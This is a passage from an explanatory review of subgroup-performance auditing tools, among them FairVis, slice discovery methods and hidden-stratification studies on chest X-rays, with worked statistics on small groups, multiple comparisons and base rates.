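2. It sorts similar records into *K* clusters with a standard method called K-means. The method starts with *K* central points, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its records, and repeats. The user chooses *K*, and a smaller number gives larger, less distinct clusters.
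3. It calculates the model's performance on each cluster.
4. It lists the clusters from worst to best on a measure the user chooses, such as accuracy or false positive rate. The user can filter out small clusters.

The clustering does not use the model's errors, so a cluster can combine people the model serves well with similar people it serves badly, and its average error may look unremarkable. Slice Finder, an earlier tool, instead starts with broad groups and adds conditions until the model's loss in a group is significantly different. Cabrera and colleagues preferred clustering partly because it lets users rank the same groups by any measure.

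FairVis describes each cluster by its *dominant features*, the variables on which its members are most alike, because a cluster has no exact definition such as "women over 60". It finds these features with entropy, the measure used in the Shannon index, which is lowest when all members of the cluster share one value. The entropy of sex is 0.06 in a cluster that is 99% women and 0.69 in one that is half women. FairVis lists the variables with the lowest entropy first.

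Low entropy doesn't always make a variable informative. If 95% of the people in a dataset were born in the United States, country of birth will look dominant in almost every cluster. A cluster's description is also only approximate. A cluster made up mostly of married women may leave out many other married women, so the model's accuracy on the cluster could differ from its accuracy on married women in general.

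### Similar groups and linked views

Once a user has found a poorly served group, FairVis can look for similar ones. To compare two groups, it calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their distributions for each variable. This is 0 when the distributions are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they don't overlap. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other are women, the divergence for sex is about 0.15. FairVis adds up the divergences for all the variables, and a low total means the groups are similar.

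This works less well for two groups that the user has defined exactly, because it mostly counts the variables on which they differ. For these groups, FairVis changes one or two of a group's values and looks for surprising changes in performance. If accuracy is much higher for unmarried women than for married women, marital status may be related to the errors. If the two groups have similar accuracy, the problem may affect women more broadly.

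The screen has a separate plot for each performance measure. Each plot shows every subgroup as a line and marks the dataset's average. Pointing at a group on one plot highlights it on all the others. The user can also pin a group and compare it side by side with another. The comparison includes each group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive outcome. The base rate helps explain differences in accuracy, like those between the invented hospital's mild and severe cases.

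### Married women in the income data

Cabrera and colleagues illustrate FairVis with an imaginary data scientist who wants to offer loan forgiveness to people on low incomes. She trains a small neural network on the Adult census data to predict who earns less than $50,000 a year. The network's overall accuracy is 85%.

She first compares the sexes and finds that the model is almost 10 percentage points more accurate for women. Chen and colleagues also found higher accuracy for women in their experiment on the same data. But the suggested group with the lowest accuracy, about 71%, consists mainly of married women whose relationship in the household is "wife", which a comparison by sex alone would not have shown.

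The data scientist then compares women with different marital statuses and household relationships. Among the groups similar to the suggested one, accuracy is lowest for married women recorded as "own child", who appear to live with their parents. There are only 44 of them, and fewer than 20% have a positive outcome. She suspects the group's small size and skewed base rate cause the low accuracy, and plans to collect more data and try a more flexible model.

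### What 44 people can show

Suppose the network had been right about 31 of the 44 women, or 70%. The 95% Wilson interval would run from about 56% to 82%, which excludes the overall accuracy of 85%. The network would therefore seem to be less accurate for this group than it is overall.

However, that interval assumes that the data scientist chose the group in advance, when she found it by looking for the lowest accuracy among several groups. If 20 groups each had 44 members and the network's true accuracy was 85% for all of them, the lowest measured accuracy would still average about 74%. When a tool sorts groups by error, small groups often reach the top of the list by chance.

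Estimates of specific types of error are even less certain. At most eight of the 44 women had a positive outcome, so a different prediction for any one of them would change the true positive rate by at least 12.5 percentage points.

The skewed base rate is also a doubtful explanation for the low accuracy. A model that predicted a negative outcome for all 44 women would be right more than 80% of the time. For accuracy to be much lower, the network must often predict positive outcomes for women whose outcomes are negative, perhaps because it treats these women like other married women. The data scientist could check this with the false positive rate, which she can measure on at least 36 of the women.

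The group is therefore worth investigating with more data, but results for 44 people can't show that a shortage of training examples caused the errors. FairVis counts the records that the user has loaded. If these are test records, the user can use the count to judge how rough the accuracy estimate is, but not how many similar people were in the training data.

The same problem arises in the paper's other example, which uses ProPublica's COMPAS data. The false positive rate is 43% for black men, against an average of about 29%. One of the suggested groups, made up mainly of white women charged with a felony, has 249 members and a false positive rate of 39%. The imaginary data scientist wonders whether this group was too small to get priority in training. But the predictions come from COMPAS, and ProPublica collected these records to audit the tool, so the group's size here is weak evidence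 of its size in the data used to train COMPAS.

About 137 of the 249 people did not re-offend, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate is roughly 31% to 47%. The lower end is just above the average, and the interval is not adjusted for the number of groups searched.

Cabrera and colleagues did not test FairVis with users. Their two examples show how someone could use it, and the COMPAS example confirms a disparity that ProPublica had already reported. They left it to future work to test whether the suggested groups are the ones users consider important.

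### A short list or a full screen

A tool that detects gaps automatically can show only the gaps, or show every result and highlight the gaps. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) compared these two designs in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*. All 16 participants had trained machine learning models, and six had audited models for bias.

Participants imagined they were consultants auditing models that rated employees as below, meeting or above requirements. They had up to ten minutes with each design to choose results that deserved further investigation. For each combination of sex and ethnicity, the tool calculated ten performance measures and compared them with the same measures for everyone outside the group. It flagged a measure if the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

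Each design had 12 flagged measures. One listed only these, but users could click on a group's name to see its other results. The other showed all the results and highlighted the flagged ones in yellow. Everyone used both designs, with different data for each, and the order varied.

| Average per participant | Full screen with highlights | List of flagged measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged measures chosen | 7.31 | 8.19 |
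| Unflagged measures chosen | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Share of choices that were flagged | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| Time taken | 7.7 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

Only the differences in the second and third rows were statistically significant. With the list, participants rarely chose unflagged measures, although the researchers had told them how to see those measures. Eight participants preferred the list, seven preferred the full screen and one was neutral. Some found the full screen overwhelming, while others liked being able to compare everything.

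Law and colleagues recommend a list when there are many results and missing a few would do little harm, and a full screen when there are few results and a thorough check matters. They have no tested solution for audits that have many results and must also be thorough. An audit of intersectional subgroups for a hospital or lender would often be of this kind.

The study measured which measures people chose but did not assess whether those choices were right. Some of the unflagged measures they chose could have been unimportant. Some of the flags could also have been false alarms, because the tool ran many significance tests.

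A list based on significance tests is particularly poor at finding representation bias. Even a large gap in a very small group may not be significant, so the list tends to leave out the groups with the fewest records. One participant noticed low accuracy that the tool had not flagged, saw that the group was under-represented in the training data, and marked it for investigation. He could do this because the researchers had added statistics about the training data after people who tried an early version asked for them.

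### Whether people identify the right groups

To learn whether a tool leads people to correct conclusions, researchers have to check those conclusions against the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues did this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) for *slice discovery*, the automatic search for subgroups, or "slices", on which a model does badly. They studied photographs, and photo datasets usually have no columns for features such as weather or lighting. The algorithm returns a set of similar images on which the model makes many errors, and a person has to work out what the images have in common.

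The researchers trained a model to detect objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. They compared two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, with a random selection of the model's errors. Each method produced 20 slices. The 15 participants, all computer science students, each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images and described a group they thought the model did badly on.

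This produced 180 descriptions. The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description, and found at least 15 images for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

Participants' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. This is good evidence that a discovery tool can help, but more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong even with Domino.

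Participants' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice. Of those descriptions, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. This is probably because the algorithms tend to select images that the model got wrong. Suppose a model misses 40 of 200 stop signs photographed in snow, the same 20% as in other weather. An algorithm could return 20 of those 40 errors, and a user who saw them would naturally blame the snow.

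Three participants looked at each slice, and for 75% of the slices from the two algorithms, at least one described a different group from the others. Two auditors using the same tool could therefore recommend collecting different data.

Johnson and colleagues suggest showing users examples that contradict their explanation, such as snowy photographs in which the model did find the sign. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that aims to find every example that fits a description so that users can check their explanation. Finding those examples is easier with tabular data. A FairVis user can select "female", "married" and "wife" and see the accuracy for everyone with those values, instead of relying on the suggested cluster.

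Checking and revising a description seems to help. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes AdaVision, a tool in which users type a topic, such as "stop sign in snow", and label the model's results on matching images. The tool then looks for more images like those the model got wrong and suggests new topics. Forty people used both the full tool and a version without these suggestions. With the full tool, they found nearly twice as many errors, and 12 of them found at least two topics with frequent errors, compared with only one person using the reduced version.

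The researchers also tested topics from AdaVision and Domino on new images. With a strong image classifier, the average error rate was 28% for AdaVision's topics and 7% to 9% for Domino's. These figures are compatible with Domino's good result in the 2023 study, because this test used a different model and software wrote the descriptions of Domino's groups. AdaVision's users could also change a topic when new images didn't support it. The comparison isn't entirely independent, since one of the researchers ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six categories.

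Some newer evaluations are less informative. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that all four participants preferred a new slice discovery tool to its predecessor on every criterion, but preference is weak evidence of accuracy when convincing slices can be wrong.

### Sorting by the worst result

Putting the worst groups first makes them easy to find, but direct evidence for this design is limited. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard for a system that suggests job vacancies. Its home page shows the three groups with the most bias according to a combined fairness score. The score reflects how often the system suggests vacancies to each group and whether it treats similar people alike, so it doesn't measure prediction error.

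The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each chose an attribute, such as age, and tried to name the group that experienced the most bias. Forty-two were correct, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to be correct.

Scores on a test of how the fairness measures worked did not predict success at the task. The median score after the task was 43%, and people's confidence in their understanding was only weakly related to their scores. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can identify the worst group without knowing what the measures mean. That may be enough to start an investigation, but choosing a remedy requires more understanding. Everyone used the same dashboard, so the study can't show whether putting the worst groups first helped.

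Which subgroup ranks worst can also depend on the criterion. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) lets users rank subgroups by several criteria at once, including error rate, the share of all the model's errors that occur in the group, and how simple the group is to describe. In a study, 13 data scientists used the tool on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. Eleven ranked groups by how common an outcome such as dissatisfaction or model error was in each group, and seven also used the share of all such cases that fell in the group.

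These criteria can rank groups in opposite orders. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on 20,000 people. If it is wrong about 20 people in a group of 50, the group's error rate is 40%, but the group accounts for only 2% of all errors. A group of 5,000 with an error rate of 8% accounts for 40% of them. The small group therefore ranks above the large one by error rate but below it by share of errors. A team looking for representation bias should be wary of relying on the share of errors.

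### Showing how many records a group has

Users ask for group sizes and take them into account. In a trial of another tool with four data scientists and engineers, one participant said they immediately noticed poorly performing groups with many records (*Visual Auditor*, 2022). One Divisi user looked for groups that made up about 10% of the dataset. Focusing on larger groups is a sensible way to avoid chance results, but it also draws attention away from groups with few records.

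Five people who tried an early version of FairAware overlooked its warnings about small groups, so the researchers hid those groups' results and showed only each group's name, its size and a "not enough data" label. This prevents users from drawing conclusions from a handful of people. An auditor also needs to treat the label as a finding, since the training set may have too few examples of that group as well.

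Showing how much training data each group had can also change how people judge a gap in accuracy. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with some knowledge of machine learning, about a system that predicts cancer in two racial groups. Participants saw the accuracy of models trained separately on each group and, in some cases, the amount of training data for each group. They then rated the fairness of three possible final systems, two with equal accuracy for both groups and one that kept the original gap.

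When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants on average gave the highest ratings to the system that kept the gap. That system's lead over the others was statistically significant in three of four comparisons when the group with lower accuracy had more data, but was not significant when that group had less data. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that people are less willing to accept a gap when a shortage of data could explain it.

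This is experimental evidence that showing counts affects people's judgement, but not that their judgement improves. In the chest X-ray studies, a group's share of the training data often explained its performance poorly, so users who see a low count beside a low accuracy could easily blame the shortage when the real cause is a shortcut or a missing variable.

### Showing uncertainty

Five of the 13 people who tried Divisi wondered whether its subgroups reflected chance or misleading correlations. Divisi had no way to test this, but it did search for groups in one part of the data and evaluate them in another. This split helps correct the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst result. If all 20 groups in the earlier example had a true accuracy of 85%, the group that looked worst in the first part would average 85% in the second. But splitting the data leaves fewer records of small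 groups in each part.

Law and colleagues displayed p-values, and participants often mentioned low ones when explaining why they had chosen flagged measures. Both designs included p-values, so the study can't show whether seeing them led to better choices.

The best evidence on displaying variation comes from charts about people's incomes and other outcomes, not model errors. In the first experiment in *Dispersion vs Disparity* (Holder and Xiong, 2022), 329 people saw charts of restaurant workers' pay by group. Some saw bars for the group averages, while others saw the averages along with a dot for each worker. Those who saw bars agreed more strongly that the groups differed because of personal qualities, such as how hard they worked. The difference was about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

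Showing the spread of individual results may therefore discourage readers from blaming a group for its results. A model's accuracy needs a different display, because each prediction is either right or wrong. A range such as "56% to 82%" would show how uncertain an accuracy estimate from 44 records is. There are strong statistical reasons to include a range, but none of these studies tested whether it helps people find poorly served groups.

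### Linking several views

Linked views, as in FairVis, let a user see a group's size, base rate and errors together. Divisi adds a map that shows where subgroups overlap. Nine of the 13 study participants used the map, and six of them removed groups that covered nearly the same passengers. One participant saw from the map that the selected groups left out many of the model's errors. Most of the people who used it to refine their selection had more experience of subgroup analysis, so beginners may not benefit as much.

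Extra views can also go unused. FairAware has a page designed to help users investigate the cause of a bias by showing how attributes relate to one another. Only ten of the 70 participants used it for that task, and 16 named it the least helpful part of the dashboard. Some of those who praised the page had misread its graph.

No study here compared linked views with the same information on separate screens. A plain spreadsheet would be another useful comparison. Bäuerle, Turker and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces*, report that practitioners who check datasets with thousands of labels usually sort a spreadsheet by one column and skim the numbers. Researchers could give some people a spreadsheet and others a linked dashboard for the same model with known weaknesses, then count how many poorly served groups each person correctly identified.

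## Poorly served patient groups that no recorded category reveals

FairVis sorts people by the columns of a table, so it can't find a group defined by something nobody recorded. This is a particular problem for medical images, which contain many details that the accompanying records leave out. In October 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* described a search for such groups in chest X-rays read by a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The researchers compared the model's performance gaps between the groups they discovered with those between recorded categories such as sex, age and race.

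### Groups without a column

If no column records which patients have a pacemaker, an analyst can't count them or calculate the model's accuracy for them. Comparing accuracy across recorded categories may not help either. Suppose 5% of women and 5% of men have a pacemaker, and a model is correct for 60% of these patients and 90% of everyone else. Its accuracy is then 88.5% for both sexes, so a comparison by sex doesn't reveal the lower accuracy for patients with pacemakers.

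Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a pneumothorax model on the NIH chest X-rays, which have no labels for chest drains. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The patients without drains had not yet been treated, so they were most at risk.

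Reviewing errors by hand takes a lot of expert time, and the expert may not spot the pattern. Discovery algorithms propose groups automatically.

### How the method finds candidate groups

The researchers used CheXpert Plus, a version of the CheXpert collection with more information about each patient. They divided its 223,228 images into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Their method simplifies *Domino* (2022), one of the two algorithms in the user study by Johnson and colleagues. It has four steps:

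1. Train the cardiomegaly model on the training images.
2. Use a separate pretrained model, CLIP, to turn each validation and test image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
3. Sort the validation images into 15 groups with similar appearance and similar scores from the cardiomegaly model.
4. Assign each test image to the group that fits it best, and measure the cardiomegaly model's performance on each group.

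A separate model helps because a classifier may discard the details that explain its errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to their task.

To sort the images, a mixture model calculates how well each image fits each group:

fit = group's share of images × probability of the image's appearance in that group × (probability of its score in that group)^γ

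The weight γ controls how much the cardiomegaly model's score influences the grouping. Without it, this single score would have little influence, because many numbers describe each image's appearance. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, used γ = 10 for chest X-rays. With that weight, a score twice as likely in one group as in another favours the first group by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

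The original algorithm also uses the true diagnoses. The researchers left these out so that a hospital could assign new patients to groups before knowing their diagnosis.

### Describing a group in clinical terms

A cluster of images has no name, so the researchers looked for recorded characteristics that were unusually common or rare in each group. For characteristics such as sex, they measured the difference with Cohen's h:

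h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the share of the group with the characteristic and p₂ is the share of everyone else. For age and other numerical characteristics, they used Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. They kept differences that were statistically significant and at least 0.3 in size.

If half of all other patients are men, a group has to be about 65% men to reach that cut-off. If 1% of other patients have a characteristic, a group reaches the cut-off when just over 6% of its members have it. The description of group A10 includes "Pacific Islander", for example, but most of its members could belong to other ethnic groups.

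The clearest differences were in how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side. Sex had only a mild influence, in five groups. Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown", because the recorded characteristics did not fully explain what the images had in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly warns that discovered groups can remain hard to interpret clinically.

The descriptions also depend on the model that supplies the image features. When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and text, the performance gaps were similar, but four groups were linked to lung diseases, compared with none using CLIP.

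A group's description also may not be enough to identify the patients in it. The model caught only 10% of cardiomegaly cases in group A0, described as "High BMI, males", and the researchers suggest flagging patients with these characteristics for manual assessment. But it caught 47% of cases among patients with a BMI over 40 and 48% among men, compared with 47% overall. The paper doesn't report a figure for all men with a high BMI, so we can't tell whether flagging them would identify the patients the model serves badly.

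### Testing the gaps and correcting for many comparisons

The researchers compared the model's results on each group with its results on all the other test images. They did this for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears), and divided each difference by its standard error. Suppose the model is right about 83% of 400 images in a group and 87% of 20,000 others. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the 4-point gap is about 2.35 standard errors. If the model were equally accurate on both sets, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

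That would normally count as significant. But with 15 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is about 54%. A Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each gap needs a p-value below 0.05/15 = 0.0033. In the example, the gap would have to be about 5 points instead of 4.

Other corrections are less strict:

- **Holm–Bonferroni** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, used this method to search hospital records.
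- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/15, and accepts the first *k*.

Suppose the 15 p-values are 0.001, 0.0035, 0.009, 0.012 and eleven values above 0.05. One result is significant under the Bonferroni correction, two under Holm–Bonferroni and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The researchers used Bonferroni for the performance gaps and Benjamini–Hochberg for the descriptions, where a false finding does less harm.

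Their tests treat images as independent, although CheXpert averages more than three images per patient. Some of the smaller gaps may therefore be less certain than they appear.

### Larger gaps than recorded categories show

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Share with cardiomegaly | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
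| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Significant differences in accuracy | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |
| Significant differences in sensitivity | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

Among the recorded groups, Black patients had the largest gap. The model's sensitivity for them was 13 points above average, but its specificity was 5 points below average and its accuracy 3 points below.

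Discovered group A5 had the largest gap, with accuracy 0.260 lower and AUC 0.188 lower than for other images. It was the only group with a significant difference in AUC. The model flagged 98% of the A5 images that showed cardiomegaly, but also 98% of those that didn't.

### How disease frequency changes accuracy

Accuracy can differ between groups just because the outcome is more common in one of them, as the invented hospital's mild and severe cases showed. The cardiomegaly model has an overall sensitivity of 47% and specificity of 94%. If it had exactly these rates in two groups, one with the lowest disease frequency in the study and one with the highest, it would be less accurate in the second group.

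| | Group with 8% ill | Group with 61% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 47% | 47% |
| Specificity | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 65% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.5% | 70.5% |

Disease frequency alone could therefore produce a 25-point accuracy gap, nearly as large as the actual 31-point range across the discovered groups.

For a fixed sensitivity and specificity, accuracy rises with disease frequency if sensitivity is the higher of the two and falls if it is the lower. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives the example of a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, where accuracy rises from 85% to 89% as disease frequency rises from 50% to 90%. The share of flagged patients who are ill also depends on disease frequency, but balanced accuracy does not.

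Switching to balanced accuracy changes which discovered groups look worst:

| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 61% | 98% | 2% | 50% | 0.67 |
| A10 | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% | 0.87 |
| A14 | 91% | 15% | 98% | 57% | 0.82 |
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% | 70% | 0.86 |

The researchers call A10 the second-worst group, but its balanced accuracy is above average. In A14, accuracy is high even though the model misses 85% of the patients with cardiomegaly.

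Even sensitivity and specificity can change in practice with how common a disease is, because the mix of mild and severe cases often changes too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed in a high-risk population typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a low-risk one.

The AUC for a group depends on how much risk varies within that group. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model's AUC was 0.93 for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, and 0.86 for White patients. Risk varied more among Black patients, which made them easier to rank by risk. When the researchers selected White patients with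 characteristics similar to those of the Black patients, the AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference was no longer significant.

### Whether a search will always find bad groups

As with FairVis, the worst of many groups can look bad by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a language model on samples from two public benchmarks, where an existing search tool found groups of questions with high error rates. They then checked 48 properties of the questions, such as length, by shuffling each property among the questions to see how large a gap chance could produce. None of the properties had a gap that stood out from chance. The method would probably have missed moderate gaps, though, because in simulations it confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time.

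*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searched for groups in one part of the data and tested them in another, against random groups of the same size and share of positives. On five datasets, a basic search for low AUCs returned 25 top groups, which averaged 22 to 29 records depending on the dataset, and only one of them passed the test.

The chest X-ray study is better protected against chance findings. The researchers formed the groups on validation images and measured performance on test images, with at least 223 test images in each group. To check whether the method could find hidden groups, they also created some by adding two marks to the images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared on 80% of the images with cardiomegaly and 20% of the others, so a model could learn to use the marks as shortcuts. The method separated all four combinations of marks and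 captured the differences in accuracy between them.

This check shows that the method can find groups when strong hidden causes exist. It doesn't show what the method reports when there are none, and the use of the model's scores makes some gaps almost inevitable. Based on the model's overall rates, 1,000 test images would divide roughly like this:

| | Cardiomegaly | No cardiomegaly | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
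| Flagged by the model | 70 | 51 | 58% |
| Not flagged | 79 | 800 | 91% |

Splitting the images by whether the model flagged them gives accuracies of 58% and 91%, close to the 61% and 92% at the extremes of the discovered groups. Sensitivity would be 100% among the flagged images and 0% among the rest. The researchers describe A5 only by its positive predictions, so it may consist largely of flagged images with little else in common. Its low AUC fits this explanation, because scores that are all high vary less, which makes it harder to rank patients.

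The 2025 study found a similar group of skin images, with 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, on which the model was only 5% accurate. The model must have flagged nearly all the benign lesions as malignant to be wrong that often. Bissoto and colleagues also found that gaps between discovered groups grew as they gave the model's scores more weight, although these gaps were consistently larger than those between recorded categories. A stricter test would compare each discovered group with random images that have the same scores.

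### Group size and error

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports the sizes of the discovered groups but doesn't test whether smaller groups have higher error. The confidence intervals allow a rough check, since intervals narrow as groups grow. Judging by their intervals, A10 and A4 appear to be the smallest groups, and their accuracies are 76% and 89%. A5, which has the lowest accuracy, probably has around 1,000 test images. Three of the four lowest sensitivities, between 15% and 22%, are in groups that appear to be among the largest. These figures give little sign that scarcity causes the errors.

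Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that the size of a subgroup was a poor guide to how well the model performed on it. In X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, but the AUC for it was only 0.76. Metal implants and other hardware made up 11%, and the AUC for them was 0.98. One likely reason is that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

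### Checking for representation bias

The group sizes in the chest X-ray study are counts of test images. To find out whether a group was scarce in training, the researchers would have to sort the training images into the same groups and count the images in each, including those that show cardiomegaly. To test whether more training images would reduce a poorly served group's error, they would then have to add images from that group while keeping the test set and the other training images fixed.

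Subbaswamy and colleagues ran this type of experiment with a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Their search found 13 poorly served groups among 60,998 patient records. Of these groups, the model did worst on patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.986 overall. Adding training records from this group raised the AUC for these patients considerably, which suggests that more data would help. But the original model was trained on records from one hospital, the added records came from others, and the test set covered all five hospitals. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning about the other hospitals rather than from having more patients of that type.

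Researchers also need to rule out label errors. In experiments with deliberately mislabelled medical images, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* found that missed diagnoses in one group's labels significantly reduced accuracy only when a model could easily tell the groups apart. A model can probably tell discovered groups apart easily, because the method separates them by appearance.

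Shortcuts are another possible cause. Pacemakers were unusually common in A10, so the researchers retrained the model with group DRO to protect that group. Balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 points and the improvement could be due to chance. Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the model had lacked examples, because the researchers added no images.

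The search is also likely to miss the rarest groups, which are the most likely to suffer from representation bias. The smallest of the 15 groups contains 1% of the test images, so a condition that appears in 20 of the 22,281 images would probably be placed in a larger group. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of patients with HIV. If the test data includes few or none of them, searching it cannot show that a model serves them badly.
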